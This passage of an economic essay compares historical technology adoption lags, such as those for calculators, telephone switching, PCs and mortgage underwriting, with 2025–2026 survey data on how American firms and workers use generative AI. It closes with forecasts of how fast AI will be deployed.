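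| Cars | 1885, first petrol-engine vehicle | 39 | 103 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell in a laboratory | 56 | 68 |
| Electric cars | 1973, prototype | 37 | 40 |
| Personal computers | 1973, first with a microprocessor | 14 | 19 |
| Cellphones | 1973, first call | 14 | 19 |
| Internet | 1983, TCP/IP protocol | 6 | 10 |
| 3G | 2001, public launch | 7 | 12 |
| 4G | 2009, commercial launch | 2 | 4 |

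Comin and Hobijn included a country only if it had more than ten annual figures for a technology, and the CHAT data end in 2003. A country's internet figures therefore had to begin by 1993, which limited its arrival lag to 10 years. For PCs and cellphones the limit was 20 years. WIPO doesn't mention this rule, but it builds on the same data, and its longest lags are 10 years for the internet and 19 for both PCs and cellphones. Countries that went online in the late 1990s are probably missing, which would make the 6-year average for the internet far too low for the world as a whole.

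Counting the countries that a technology reached within a fixed time avoids this problem, because latecomers missing from the data cannot affect the count. Within 20 years, PCs reached nearly all of the 63 countries with usable estimates. Electricity reached only seven of its 73 countries in 19 years. WIPO discarded its estimates for another 45 countries, but even if electricity had reached all of those within 19 years, the total would be only 52. New technologies therefore reach more countries sooner than they used to, although the averages exaggerate how much sooner.

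The start dates exaggerate it further. WIPO counts 3G and 4G from the day customers could use them, but solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a prototype. 4G's lag would be longer than 2 years if it were counted from the first laboratory version. The estimates for technologies invented after 1990 also come entirely from three generations of mobile network, each of which could use some of the previous generation's sites and customers.

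Some newer products can also rely on networks that older ones had to wait for. Electricity's 49 years include the time countries took to build power stations and lines, which PCs could then use. WIPO similarly contrasts chatbots, which spread over the existing internet, with electric cars, which need charging stations. The average arrival lag of electric cars is 37 years, almost the same as the 39 years for the original car. Recent lags are therefore a reasonable guide only for products that don't need new infrastructure.

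A narrower problem is that the household figures cover consumer goods. A family can start using a microwave oven on the day it arrives, but AT&T needed two or three years to prepare one telephone exchange for automatic switching, and neither faster shipping nor higher household incomes would have helped much. Kenny and Yang's finding that poorer countries caught up more slowly in production technologies is another reason to be cautious about applying household trends to firms.

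After these corrections, two parts of the claim still hold. Technologies now reach many countries within 20 years of being invented, which was rare in the nineteenth century. New goods also went from limited to general use in American households faster in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The evidence does not show that new technologies reach their first 10% of users any sooner, or that firms have become quicker to reorganise their work around a new machine.

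### How much of this is cognitive automation?

Very few of the technologies in these datasets perform a mental task. The table shows how many do, with computers and the internet in a separate column because they serve many purposes.

| Dataset or study | Technologies | Task-specific cognitive automation | Computers and the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT | 104 | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 0 | 2 |
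| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| WIPO | 31 | 0 | 2 |

The cash machine is the only technology in CHAT that clearly automates a mental task, because it checks a customer's account and counts out money as a bank teller would. Three overlapping measures of card payments could also count, since a terminal does some of the checking and recording that a shop assistant once did by hand. None of the three studies estimated an arrival lag for cash machines or card payments. None of the household goods that Epoch AI names automates a mental task.

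CHAT often counts the equipment used around a mental task but not the machine that took the task over, so a country could automate the task without changing any figure in the dataset. For example, CHAT counts telephones the same way whether an operator or an automatic switch connects the calls. It also counts mammography machines, but not the software that marks suspicious areas on the images.

The average lag of 41 to 45 years is therefore a base rate for how long ships, railways, power and vehicles took to reach new countries. Only PCs come close to office automation, and their estimated lag is about 14 years.

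## The lags side by side, and the shape of growth

The country datasets include very little automation of mental work, so the table below collects lags from the individual histories. It omits Hollerith's tabulator and eBay's translator because an adoption rate can't be calculated from a single buyer. It also omits general-purpose computers because they do many tasks. Lags are in years from first sale, and a blank cell means no figure exists.

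| Technology | Population counted | First demonstration | First sale | Lag to 10% | Lag to 50% | Ceiling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical calculator | US business offices | 1820 | about 1850 | | 65 | | A historian's judgement |
| Electronic calculator | West German workers | | 1961 | | over 30 | | Worker surveys |
| Automatic telephone switching | Bell telephones | 1889 | 1892 | 33 | 44 | 100% | Company records |
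| Word processing | US managers | | 1964 | | 31 | | Worker surveys |
| Spreadsheets | US workers | | 1979 | 8–14 | over 24 | | Worker surveys |
| Desktop publishing | US workers | | 1985 | over 12 | over 18 | | Worker surveys |
| Machine translation | European agencies' projects | 1954 | 1976 | | 49 | | Trade surveys |
| Computer-aided detection (CAD) | US digital screening mammograms | | 1998 | 6 | 10 | 90% or more | Clinical records |
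| Automated mortgage underwriting | Freddie Mac's loan purchases | 1994 | 1995 | under 3 | 4 | about 60% | Annual reports |

Some of these lags depend on interpolation. Bell's dial service, for example, went from 32% of telephones in 1930 to 60% in 1940, so it probably passed half in 1936. The CAD figures are rougher because the two surveys behind them were nine years apart. The calculator's lag of 65 years is an upper limit, since most offices relied on such machines by 1915 but may have done so earlier.

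### Counting from a usable product

Six of the nine technologies reached half of the population counted. The next table gives their lags from two other dates: the first demonstration and the first product good and cheap enough for ordinary buyers. No demonstration date is available for word processing or CAD, so their lags in the first column start at first sale and are slightly too short.

| Technology | Half reached | Lag from demonstration | First usable product | Lag from usable product |
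|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical calculator | 1915 | 95 | 1887, Comptometer | 28 |
| Telephone switching | 1936 | 47 | 1917, AT&T's engineers recommend it | 19 |
| Word processing | 1995 | 31 | about 1980, programs for small computers | 15 |
| Machine translation | 2025 | 71 | 2016, neural systems | 9 |
| CAD | 2008 | 10 | 2002, Medicare pays extra | 6 |
| Mortgage underwriting | 1999 | 5 | 1995, public release | 4 |

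Counted from demonstration, the lags range from 5 to 95 years, with a median of 39. Counted from the first usable product, they range from 4 to 28 years, with a median of 12. The later start date cuts the standard deviation from 35 years to 9, so the choice of start date accounts for roughly three-quarters of the spread in years. It accounts for less of the spread in proportional terms, since the longest lag is still 7 times the shortest, down from 19 times.

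The second set of lags depends on hindsight, because it is easy to call a product usable from the year people started buying it. Earlier dates are easy to defend. Telephone switching could count as usable from 1905, when a redesign let it compete with operators; machine translation from 2006, when Google launched its service; and CAD from 1998, when the FDA approved it. With those dates, the median lag rises to 17 years and the range becomes 4 to 31 years, which is still much narrower than the range of lags measured from demonstration.

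Leaving out the three technologies that did not reach half of their populations also makes adoption look faster. After pocket calculators had been on sale for over 20 years, 44% of West German workers used a calculator. In 2003, fewer than half of American workers used spreadsheets, and fewer than half used desktop publishing. With all nine technologies included, the median lag from a usable product is about 19 years instead of 12. Word processing counts as having reached half only because the table measures its use among managers. It had not reached half of all American workers by 2003.

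### Earlier compilations

Grubler compiled two much larger samples, of 117 and 265 American cases, and measured each case's takeover time. The averages were between 40 and 60 years, but the most common values were between 15 and 30. A few very slow changes raised the averages, and the samples include social trends such as literacy as well as machines. Most takeover times for mental work are around or below the 15-to-30-year range: about 4 to 6 years for mortgage underwriting, 7 to 9 for CAD and 22 to 31 for calculators in West Germany.

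Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, studied 13 energy technologies and consumer products, including the car, the video recorder and the cash machine. They counted the years until use reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years from invention (range 20 to 69) and 18 years from market launch. The six technologies above took a median of about 38 years from first sale to reach half of their populations. Half is a later milestone than 20% of the peak, but this probably explains only part of the difference. For instance, manufacturers sold calculators for decades before most offices had much reason to buy one.

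Gross and colleagues' method also shortens some of the recent lags, because when use of a product is still growing, they treat its current level as the peak. If 10 million people use a product today and 40 million eventually will, the 20% mark is 2 million users by today's count but 8 million by the final count, a level the product reached later.

*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, another study of energy technology, looked only at the early years. It found that the period of experiments and first small markets lasted 22 years on average across 16 technologies. The median gap between demonstration and usable product in the table above is also 22 years. The match is partly luck, since the six gaps range from 1 to 67 years and the two studies define the period differently. Still, it suggests that office machines are not the only technologies that take a long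 time to become usable products.

Informal compilations mostly give dates or numbers of users. *Some examples of technology timelines* lists milestones for speech recognition, machine translation and other technologies, but no shares of a population. A chart by the research group AI Impacts, reproduced by Epoch AI, compares how quickly popular apps gained users. Its figures are useful for ranking the apps, but they can't be used to calculate a lag to 10% or 50%.

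### What is the ceiling for computer use?

Most of the technologies in the table have too few data points to test a growth curve. Computer use at work is better documented, because the US government asked about it in five October surveys. Krueger reports that 24.6% of workers used a computer at work in 1984, and NCES reports 56.1% for 2003. The table shows two logistic curves through those two figures, one assuming that every worker will eventually use a computer and the other that use will level off at 65%.

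| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| ln(share/(K - share)) in 1984 | ln(24.6/75.4) = -1.12 | ln(24.6/40.4) = -0.50 |
| ln(share/(K - share)) in 2003 | ln(56.1/43.9) = 0.25 | ln(56.1/8.9) = 1.84 |
| Growth rate k (difference divided by 19 years) | 0.07 per year | 0.12 per year |
| Takeover time (4.39/k) | 61 years | 36 years |
| Share this implies for 1993 | 38% | 42% |

Both curves pass exactly through the first and last surveys, but one gives a takeover time 25 years longer than the other. The actual figure for 1993 was 45.8%, higher than either curve implies. A curve with a ceiling of 60% comes within about 1.5 percentage points of all three surveys in between and gives a takeover time of only 28 years.

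A forecaster in 1989 had only the first two survey results, 24.6% in 1984 and 37.4% in 1989. The next table shows curves fitted to those two results and extended to later years.

| Assumed ceiling | Takeover time | Forecast for 1993 | Forecast for 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 44% | 49% |
| 65% | 27 years | 47% | 60% |
| 100% | 36 years | 49% | 76% |
| Survey result | | 45.8% | 56.1% |

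The three forecasts for 1993 are only five points apart, and the survey result falls among them. Even after four more years, the data could not have ruled out a ceiling of 50% or 100% with much confidence. By 2003 the forecasts are 27 points apart. Early data can support a good forecast for the next few years but provide very little evidence about where growth will stop.

A statistical program can also get the ceiling wrong. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that standard methods tend to set the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is visible. The estimates also vary a lot from one dataset to another.

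The kinds of work people did were a better guide to where computer use would level off than the shape of the curve. Krueger found that in 1989 over 60% of employees in banking and insurance used a computer, compared with less than 15% in agriculture and construction. A forecaster could have guessed a ceiling for each industry and weighted it by that industry's share of employment. The contrast remained in 2003, when 81% of workers in management, business and finance used a computer, compared with 19% in construction and mining, according to NCES. The ceiling for the whole workforce therefore also depends on how many people work in each kind of job, which changes over time.

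### One curve or several

Mortgage underwriting comes closest to a textbook S-curve. The automated share of Freddie Mac's purchases climbed from 36% to 56% in two years, then flattened at around 60%. But the data don't cover the slow start, and a refinancing boom caused some of the rapid rise.

The automation of telephone switching followed a straighter line. Dial service gained 3.0 percentage points a year in the 1920s and 2.8 in the 1930s, then took another 38 years to gain the last 40 points. Jakhmola's *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* describes a similar shape for wind and solar power. After an erratic start and a short acceleration, each typically grew fairly steadily, by about 0.7 percentage points of electricity generation a year, with faster and slower spells. A steady rate makes sense when installation is the bottleneck, as it was for AT&T, which could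 prepare only so many exchanges at once, however many cities would have benefited.

Calculators, word processing and machine translation spread in waves, because pocket models, personal computers and neural systems, respectively, brought in new users. A single curve mixes these different products and buyers, and a forecaster who fits it to the first wave will set the ceiling too low. Grubler describes a similar pattern for cars, which had replaced horses by the 1930s and then kept spreading because people found new uses for them, such as commuting from suburbs.

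The time between waves may also matter. *Multigeneration innovation diffusion*, a study of 45 technologies in 15 industries, found that buyers took up a new generation more slowly when more time had passed since the previous one, because they resisted upgrading. Google's neural translation system came ten years after its statistical one, and ChatGPT followed six years later, so if the pattern holds, uptake should have been faster for ChatGPT than for neural translation. The trade surveys of translators start too late to check this.

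Other researchers see much more regularity. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted growth curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found very similar shapes. The best-fitting curve was asymmetrical, unlike the logistic. When they tested forecasts on past data, the central estimate was typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even when forecasting decades ahead with only 5% of the growth completed.

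That is impressive for something like solar power, whose output can grow a thousandfold. It is less helpful for a share of workers, since a forecast of 40% that is right to within a factor of two allows anything from 20% to 80%. The method also assumes that the technology will follow an S-curve, and the data cleaning described in Wagenvoort's thesis kept only series that covered a complete curve. A forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new office machine will complete one.

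Tankwa (2026) argues more cautiously, in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, that S-curves are common patterns that neither explain growth nor guarantee that it will continue. People are especially likely to be overconfident when they fit these curves to young technologies. The histories of office machines mostly support this view, because the curves did not show in advance when a better product would start a new wave.

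### Automations that stalled

Every technology in the comparison table found a lasting use, but many other machines did not. Expert systems are the best-documented failure among programs for mental work. They applied rules that developers collected from human specialists, for example to diagnose machine faults. Countrywide's 1993 underwriting program was a late example.

Expert systems looked more successful in published accounts than in a survey of British organisations. In a 1989 market review, the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* described companies that had built a few systems, found that they worked and become steadily more confident. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, some of which cut tasks from days to minutes. But these records came from published articles, which rarely cover systems that nobody uses.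 *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations instead and found very little use of the technology.

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace what had happened to commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving. If a third survived five years, users were giving up roughly a fifth of the remaining systems each year. Forecasters had expected the market to reach $4 billion, but it reached about a tenth of that.

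According to Gill, the losses came mainly from users not accepting the systems, developers leaving, nobody having planned for maintenance, and companies changing their priorities. Most were not technical or economic failures. Unlike an adding machine, which still worked after the salesman had gone, an expert system needed someone to update its rules. Lag figures leave out such losses because they usually record when an organisation starts using a technology but not when it stops.

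Speech recognition stalled for longer but eventually recovered. The earliest speech recogniser listed in *Some examples of technology timelines* is a 1952 Bell Labs machine that recognised spoken digits. A 1976 program had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Dragon Dictate went on sale in 1990, but users had to pause after every word, and the first commercial product for continuous speech followed in 1996. According to the same compilation, voice recognition became good only with phone and home assistants, which arrived between 2008 and 2014. It is less clear how many office workers dictated to a computer in the meantime. NCES's table of computer uses for 2003 has no category for dictation, which is at most weak evidence that it was rare.

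A list of failed automations compiled in 2000 could reasonably have included speech recognition and general machine translation. Some of today's failures may also succeed with a better method, so it is safer to call them "stalled" than "failed".

### How far the sample can be trusted

Histories and datasets overrepresent technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues chose products that had sold well, partly because good data existed for them. Grubler notes that most inventions fail, citing more than a thousand American patents for devices to catch the sparks from steam locomotives. None solved the problem, which ended when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

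This bias affects forecasts of both whether a machine will spread and how soon. Suppose ten new office machines work well in demonstrations. Four reach half of all offices, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six never do. A historian who studies the four successes will report a median lag of 12.5 years. But a forecaster should give a new machine of this kind only a 20% chance of reaching half of offices within 12.5 years, and a 40% chance of ever doing so. The comparison table can help estimate how long success takes, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely success is.

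Few cells in the table give a lag to 10% because many of the records start too late. The surveys of computer use begin when a quarter of workers already had a computer, and the series on translation agencies' projects begins at over 30%. Extending a curve backwards is a poor substitute for earlier records. Curves fitted to computer use in 1984 and 2003 reach 10% in 1969 if the ceiling is 100% and in 1974 if it is 65%, and no survey supports either date.

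The sample is also small and mostly American. Five of the six technologies that reached half did so in American populations, and AT&T alone determined one of the lags. Even if the six were a random sample of successful automations, they would give only a rough estimate of the typical lag. The chance that all six fall on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, so we could be about 97% confident that the true median lies between the shortest and longest lags in the sample. For lags measured from a usable product, that range is 4 to 28 years.

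## Generative AI measured by the same yardsticks

Most records of office machines begin only after many people were already using them, but the US Census Bureau started asking firms about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% said they used it. Dozens of other surveys have followed. Their latest results range from about 5%, the share of American working hours that involve generative AI, to nearly 90%, in a survey with many respondents from very large companies. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things.

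### Firms in the Census survey

Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million firms in its sample and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The recent results in the table come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the bureau's data. The results before November 2025 come from Esposito and Zhang.

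| Period asked about | Question | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | 25.0% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 3 May 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.5% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
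| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |

The U.S. Census Bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to early May 2026, which matches the copy.

The unusual wording in the first row follows an executive order. The Census Bureau renamed AI in its questionnaire from 19 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Measured use went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

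Broadening the survey question in November 2025 raised measured AI use substantially. According to Allen, measured use more than doubled in manufacturing, rising by 7.5 percentage points. In professional services it rose by 10.6 points, an increase of about half. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question, but a consulting firm that used it to write reports could not, because reports are its product. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable. Use grew by 3.9 points in the last year of the old question and by 7.3 points in the first 11 months of the new one. Adoption may have sped up, but a broader question also picks up more new users.

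Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's averages of the six surveys to early October 2026 are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and between 21% and 24% for every size group below 50. Part of this gap is almost automatic, because a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. AI use also varies by industry. In the bureau's spring figures, it was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

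### Why other figures for firms are so much higher

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, measures AI adoption from its customers' payments. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* reports that 55.9% of these businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a similar figure as a share of "all businesses", though it too covers only Ramp's customers. Ramp's measure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which should make it lower than a survey of use. Yet it is higher than the Census figure, most likely because Ramp's customers are unusually willing to buy software. Some managers may also answer no to the Census question because they don't know that an employee pays for a chatbot with the company card.

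Executives report even more use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Among the American firms, the share was 78%, weighted by number of employees.

Allen thinks much of the gap between this figure and the Census result comes from counting workers instead of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026, and that weighting firms by employment raised this to 32%. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%.

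The rest must come mostly from who answered and what they counted as use. About a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may be better informed, but they may also feel pressure to look modern, as Allen suggests. Wording probably matters too, because the executives' answers distinguish several kinds of AI, such as text generation and image creation, and a list of examples can remind people of minor uses. Some firms evidently don't count an employee's chatbot as something the business uses, since the employment-weighted share rose from 32% to 41% when the Census Bureau asked whether workers used AI in their tasks.

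Benaich also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey from May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. But 36% of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary firms.

Britain has a survey closer in design to the Census one. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. They asked whether the business used AI, what percentage of staff used it and how often.

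For the share of American businesses that use AI, the Census figure of about 25% is the best available. The executive survey is less useful for tracking growth because it has so little room left to rise. In its newer round, from May to July 2026, only 4% of firms on balance expected to move from using no AI to using some within three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

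### Workers

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults about generative AI since 2024, usually every quarter. The newest results in the table come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The May figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The February figures come from a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

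| Date | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | US adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 60.8% |
| August 2026 | US workers aged 18–64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 40.5% |
| May 2026 | US workers aged 18–64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45.2% |
| May 2026 | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% |
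| February 2026 | US employees | Any AI at work, even a few times a year | 50% |
| February 2026 | US employees | Any AI at work, daily or weekly | 28% |

Use at work fell from 45.2% to 40.5% between May and August 2026, which is surprising after six straight quarterly rises. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large with samples of about 3,700 workers, the size of each wave in 2024. A summer lull doesn't explain it convincingly either, since use rose between May and August the year before. Use for any purpose fell by only one point, and the Census Bureau's figure for firms kept rising over the same months. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that another survey, by Hartley and colleagues, had also found a recent decrease in use at work.

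A change in method can shift these estimates by as much as a real change in behaviour. In early 2025 the St. Louis Fed paper reported that 26% of workers used generative AI in the August and November 2024 surveys combined. The current series gives 33.3% and 31.0% for the same surveys, about six points more on average. The safest estimate is that 40% to 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2026.

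### How much they use it

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, two-thirds of executives used AI in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Around nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

For workers in general, the Harvard tracker estimates that 5.3% of working hours involved generative AI in August 2026, down from 6.3% in May. It puts the share of hours saved at 2.1%, based on asking people how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge.

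The share of work hours spent using AI equals the share of workers who use it multiplied by the fraction of their work time they spend using it, so its growth comes from more users, more use per user, or both.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI | 33.3% | 45.2% | 36% |
| Share of all working hours | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Implied share of users' own hours | 12.3% | 13.9% | 13% |

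The last row assumes that users work the same hours as everyone else. On that assumption, about 70% of the growth came from new users, and the average user's time with AI rose only slightly, from roughly five hours a week to five and a half. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more, which may be true if new users start with light use and pull the average down.

Use is also limited within most jobs. Bick and colleagues found that at least half of workers used AI in 40% of occupations, but that at least half of the people who perform a task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks. People in the same job often use it for different things. Experience seems to matter, since workers who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks. Rules also matter, as with medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records and whose mistakes can have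 serious consequences. Only 16.8% of them used AI, although a common measure of what the technology can do predicted 61%.

Firms show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises results from the same Census questionnaire, in which 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, 15% had trained staff and 15% had built new workflows. Similarly, the first electrified factories replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. This lack of change helps explain how firms could start using AI so quickly, and it suggests that most have yet to make the complementary investment that bigger gains may require.

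Data from AI companies point to much deeper use in a few places. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share in which people handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%. Among businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude, 77% of uses were automation of this general kind, compared with about half in the chat app. Some of that difference arises because a program that sends requests automatically has nobody on hand to discuss the answer.

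The 77% and the Census Bureau's finding that 66% of AI-using firms used it only to assist people with their tasks can both be true. A firm that sends Claude a million requests counts once in the Census survey and a million times in Anthropic's data, so a small share of firms can account for most of the usage. Use is also uneven among OpenAI's customers. The company's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms. Output is only a rough guide to how deeply a firm uses AI, since an agent that writes software can generate far more text in an hour than a person asking questions.

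Anthropic's data also suggest that price was not the main obstacle. The tasks businesses most often gave the model tended to cost more than the rarer ones. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks often depended on giving the model the right background information, so some firms may have to reorganise their data first. But these results are over a year old and cover one company's customers.

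### How old is generative AI?

Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Esposito and Zhang count from what they call the first usable product. For computers they choose the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, and for generative AI, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The earlier start makes generative AI almost four years older, so surveys from 2024 and 2025 fall in years five and six instead of two and three.

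The next table shows how long each technology took to reach about 40% of American workers. Computers passed that level around the start of 1991, the internet in 2001 and generative AI in November 2025. The third column uses Esposito and Zhang's dates for the breakthroughs behind computers and AI, and WIPO's start date for the internet.

| Technology | From mass-market product | From first usable product | From technical breakthrough |
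|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 3 years (ChatGPT) | 7 years (GPT-2) | 13 years (AlexNet image recognition, 2012) |
| Internet at work | 6 years (1995) | 6 years (1995) | 18 years (TCP/IP, 1983) |
| Computers at work | 9 years (IBM PC) | 14 years (Apple II) | 19 years (microprocessor, 1971) |

Generative AI was faster than computers from every starting point, three times as fast from the first and about one and a half times as fast from the last. It was twice as fast as the internet when counting from ChatGPT, but slightly slower when counting from GPT-2.

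GPT-2 is a poor match for the Apple II. It could continue text but not reliably follow instructions, and using it took some programming skill. People could buy an Apple II in a shop and, from 1979, run a spreadsheet on it. If the count should start when a product is good and cheap enough for ordinary buyers, ChatGPT is the better starting point for AI, and the equivalent for computers falls somewhere between 1977 and 1981. That gives 3 years for AI and 9 to 14 for computers.

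### Which comparisons with the past are fair

The closest comparison is between workers who use generative AI and workers who used computers. Bick, Blandin and Deming copied the wording of the government's 1984 question, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?" Both questions count any use at all. Their survey runs online, so it could attract people who like new software, but the St. Louis Fed paper found the results consistent with other surveys, including some that did not require internet access.

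The comparison still makes PC adoption look faster than it was. The paper measures it by the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release, but many of those workers were using terminals instead of PCs. By Gartner's count, only 1.5% to 8.5% of white-collar staff had a PC in 1984, depending on the size of their workplace. Generative AI's lead over the PC at the same age is therefore larger than the published figures suggest.

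The share of adults using generative AI for any purpose, at work or outside it, passed half in the spring of 2025, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. That was about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, far sooner than the 12 years Epoch AI's household trend would suggest. But people could try generative AI free on devices they already owned, while a family that wanted a PC in 1984 had to buy one. Much of the speed of adoption comes from earlier investment in computers and networks.

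Conclusions about adoption by firms should be more cautious. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24% of firms using AI in October 2026 with the 25% of workers using computers seven years after the first PCs, but firms and workers are different populations. Gartner's count of workplaces is a better match. Fewer than 10% of workplaces had a PC in 1984 and over 35% had one in 1989, so PCs probably reached a quarter of workplaces around 1987, about six years after the IBM PC was released. AI reached about a quarter of firms just under four years after ChatGPT's release.

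Even that lead depends on how the Census words its question. Under the old wording, about 10% of firms used AI three years after ChatGPT's launch, roughly the share that had PCs three years after IBM launched its own. The newer wording is probably the fairer comparison because it is easier for firms to meet, and the PC measure is also easy to meet, since a firm needs to own only one. But the Census also counts older kinds of AI, such as voice recognition, which some firms were using before 2022. Firms have probably adopted AI faster than they adopted PCs, but the difference is much smaller than it is for individual workers.

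There is hardly any comparable history for depth of use, because the old computer surveys did not measure hours. Electric motors come closest, since historians measured their share of factory power. According to Esposito and Zhang, motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the first transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. Generative AI was involved in about 5% of working hours seven and a half years after GPT-2, or less than four years after ChatGPT. It could therefore be behind motors if the count starts with GPT-2, or ahead of them if it starts with ChatGPT. The two measures also have different upper limits, because motors could eventually drive almost any factory machine, while much of today's work consists of driving, lifting or caring for people.

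Loan Prospector handled half of Freddie Mac's purchases within four years, but it did only one job, so it is fairer to compare it with AI's use in a single task than with AI's share of all working hours. Among workers who read documents for technical information, 61.3% used AI to help, as did 60.7% of those who prepared research reports. In these leading tasks, generative AI was used by more than half of workers in under four years, about as quickly as the fastest earlier automations. But a worker counts as a user even if AI helps with only one report in ten, whereas the Loan Prospector figure is a share of all loans purchased.

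## What the base rates imply for forecasts of AI deployment

Published forecasts of when AI will transform work differ by decades, partly because they make different assumptions about how long people take to adopt a system that already works. Some forecasters assume delays similar to those of earlier technologies. Others focus on AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they finish training it, and say much less about how long a hospital or an insurer would need.

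### What forecasters assume about lags

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that they would expect slow change even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Testing their forecast therefore requires data on actual use, rather than evidence of laboratory breakthroughs or disappointing models.

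They have kept to this position since, with one growing reservation. The 2025 guide says in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) made that exception part of the main claim, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were founding a research organisation, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

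*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, by Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives figures for a similar view. It estimates that AI could do tasks worth 40% of American GDP and assumes that firms will eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23% of them, or about 9% of GDP (0.40 × 0.23). It bases the timing on PCs, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, which 40 to 50% of workers were using by the end of each technology's first decade. AI's contribution to productivity growth would then peak in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points. Because that peak is the midpoint of an S-curve, firms would have automated about half of the worthwhile tasks roughly ten years after ChatGPT's release.

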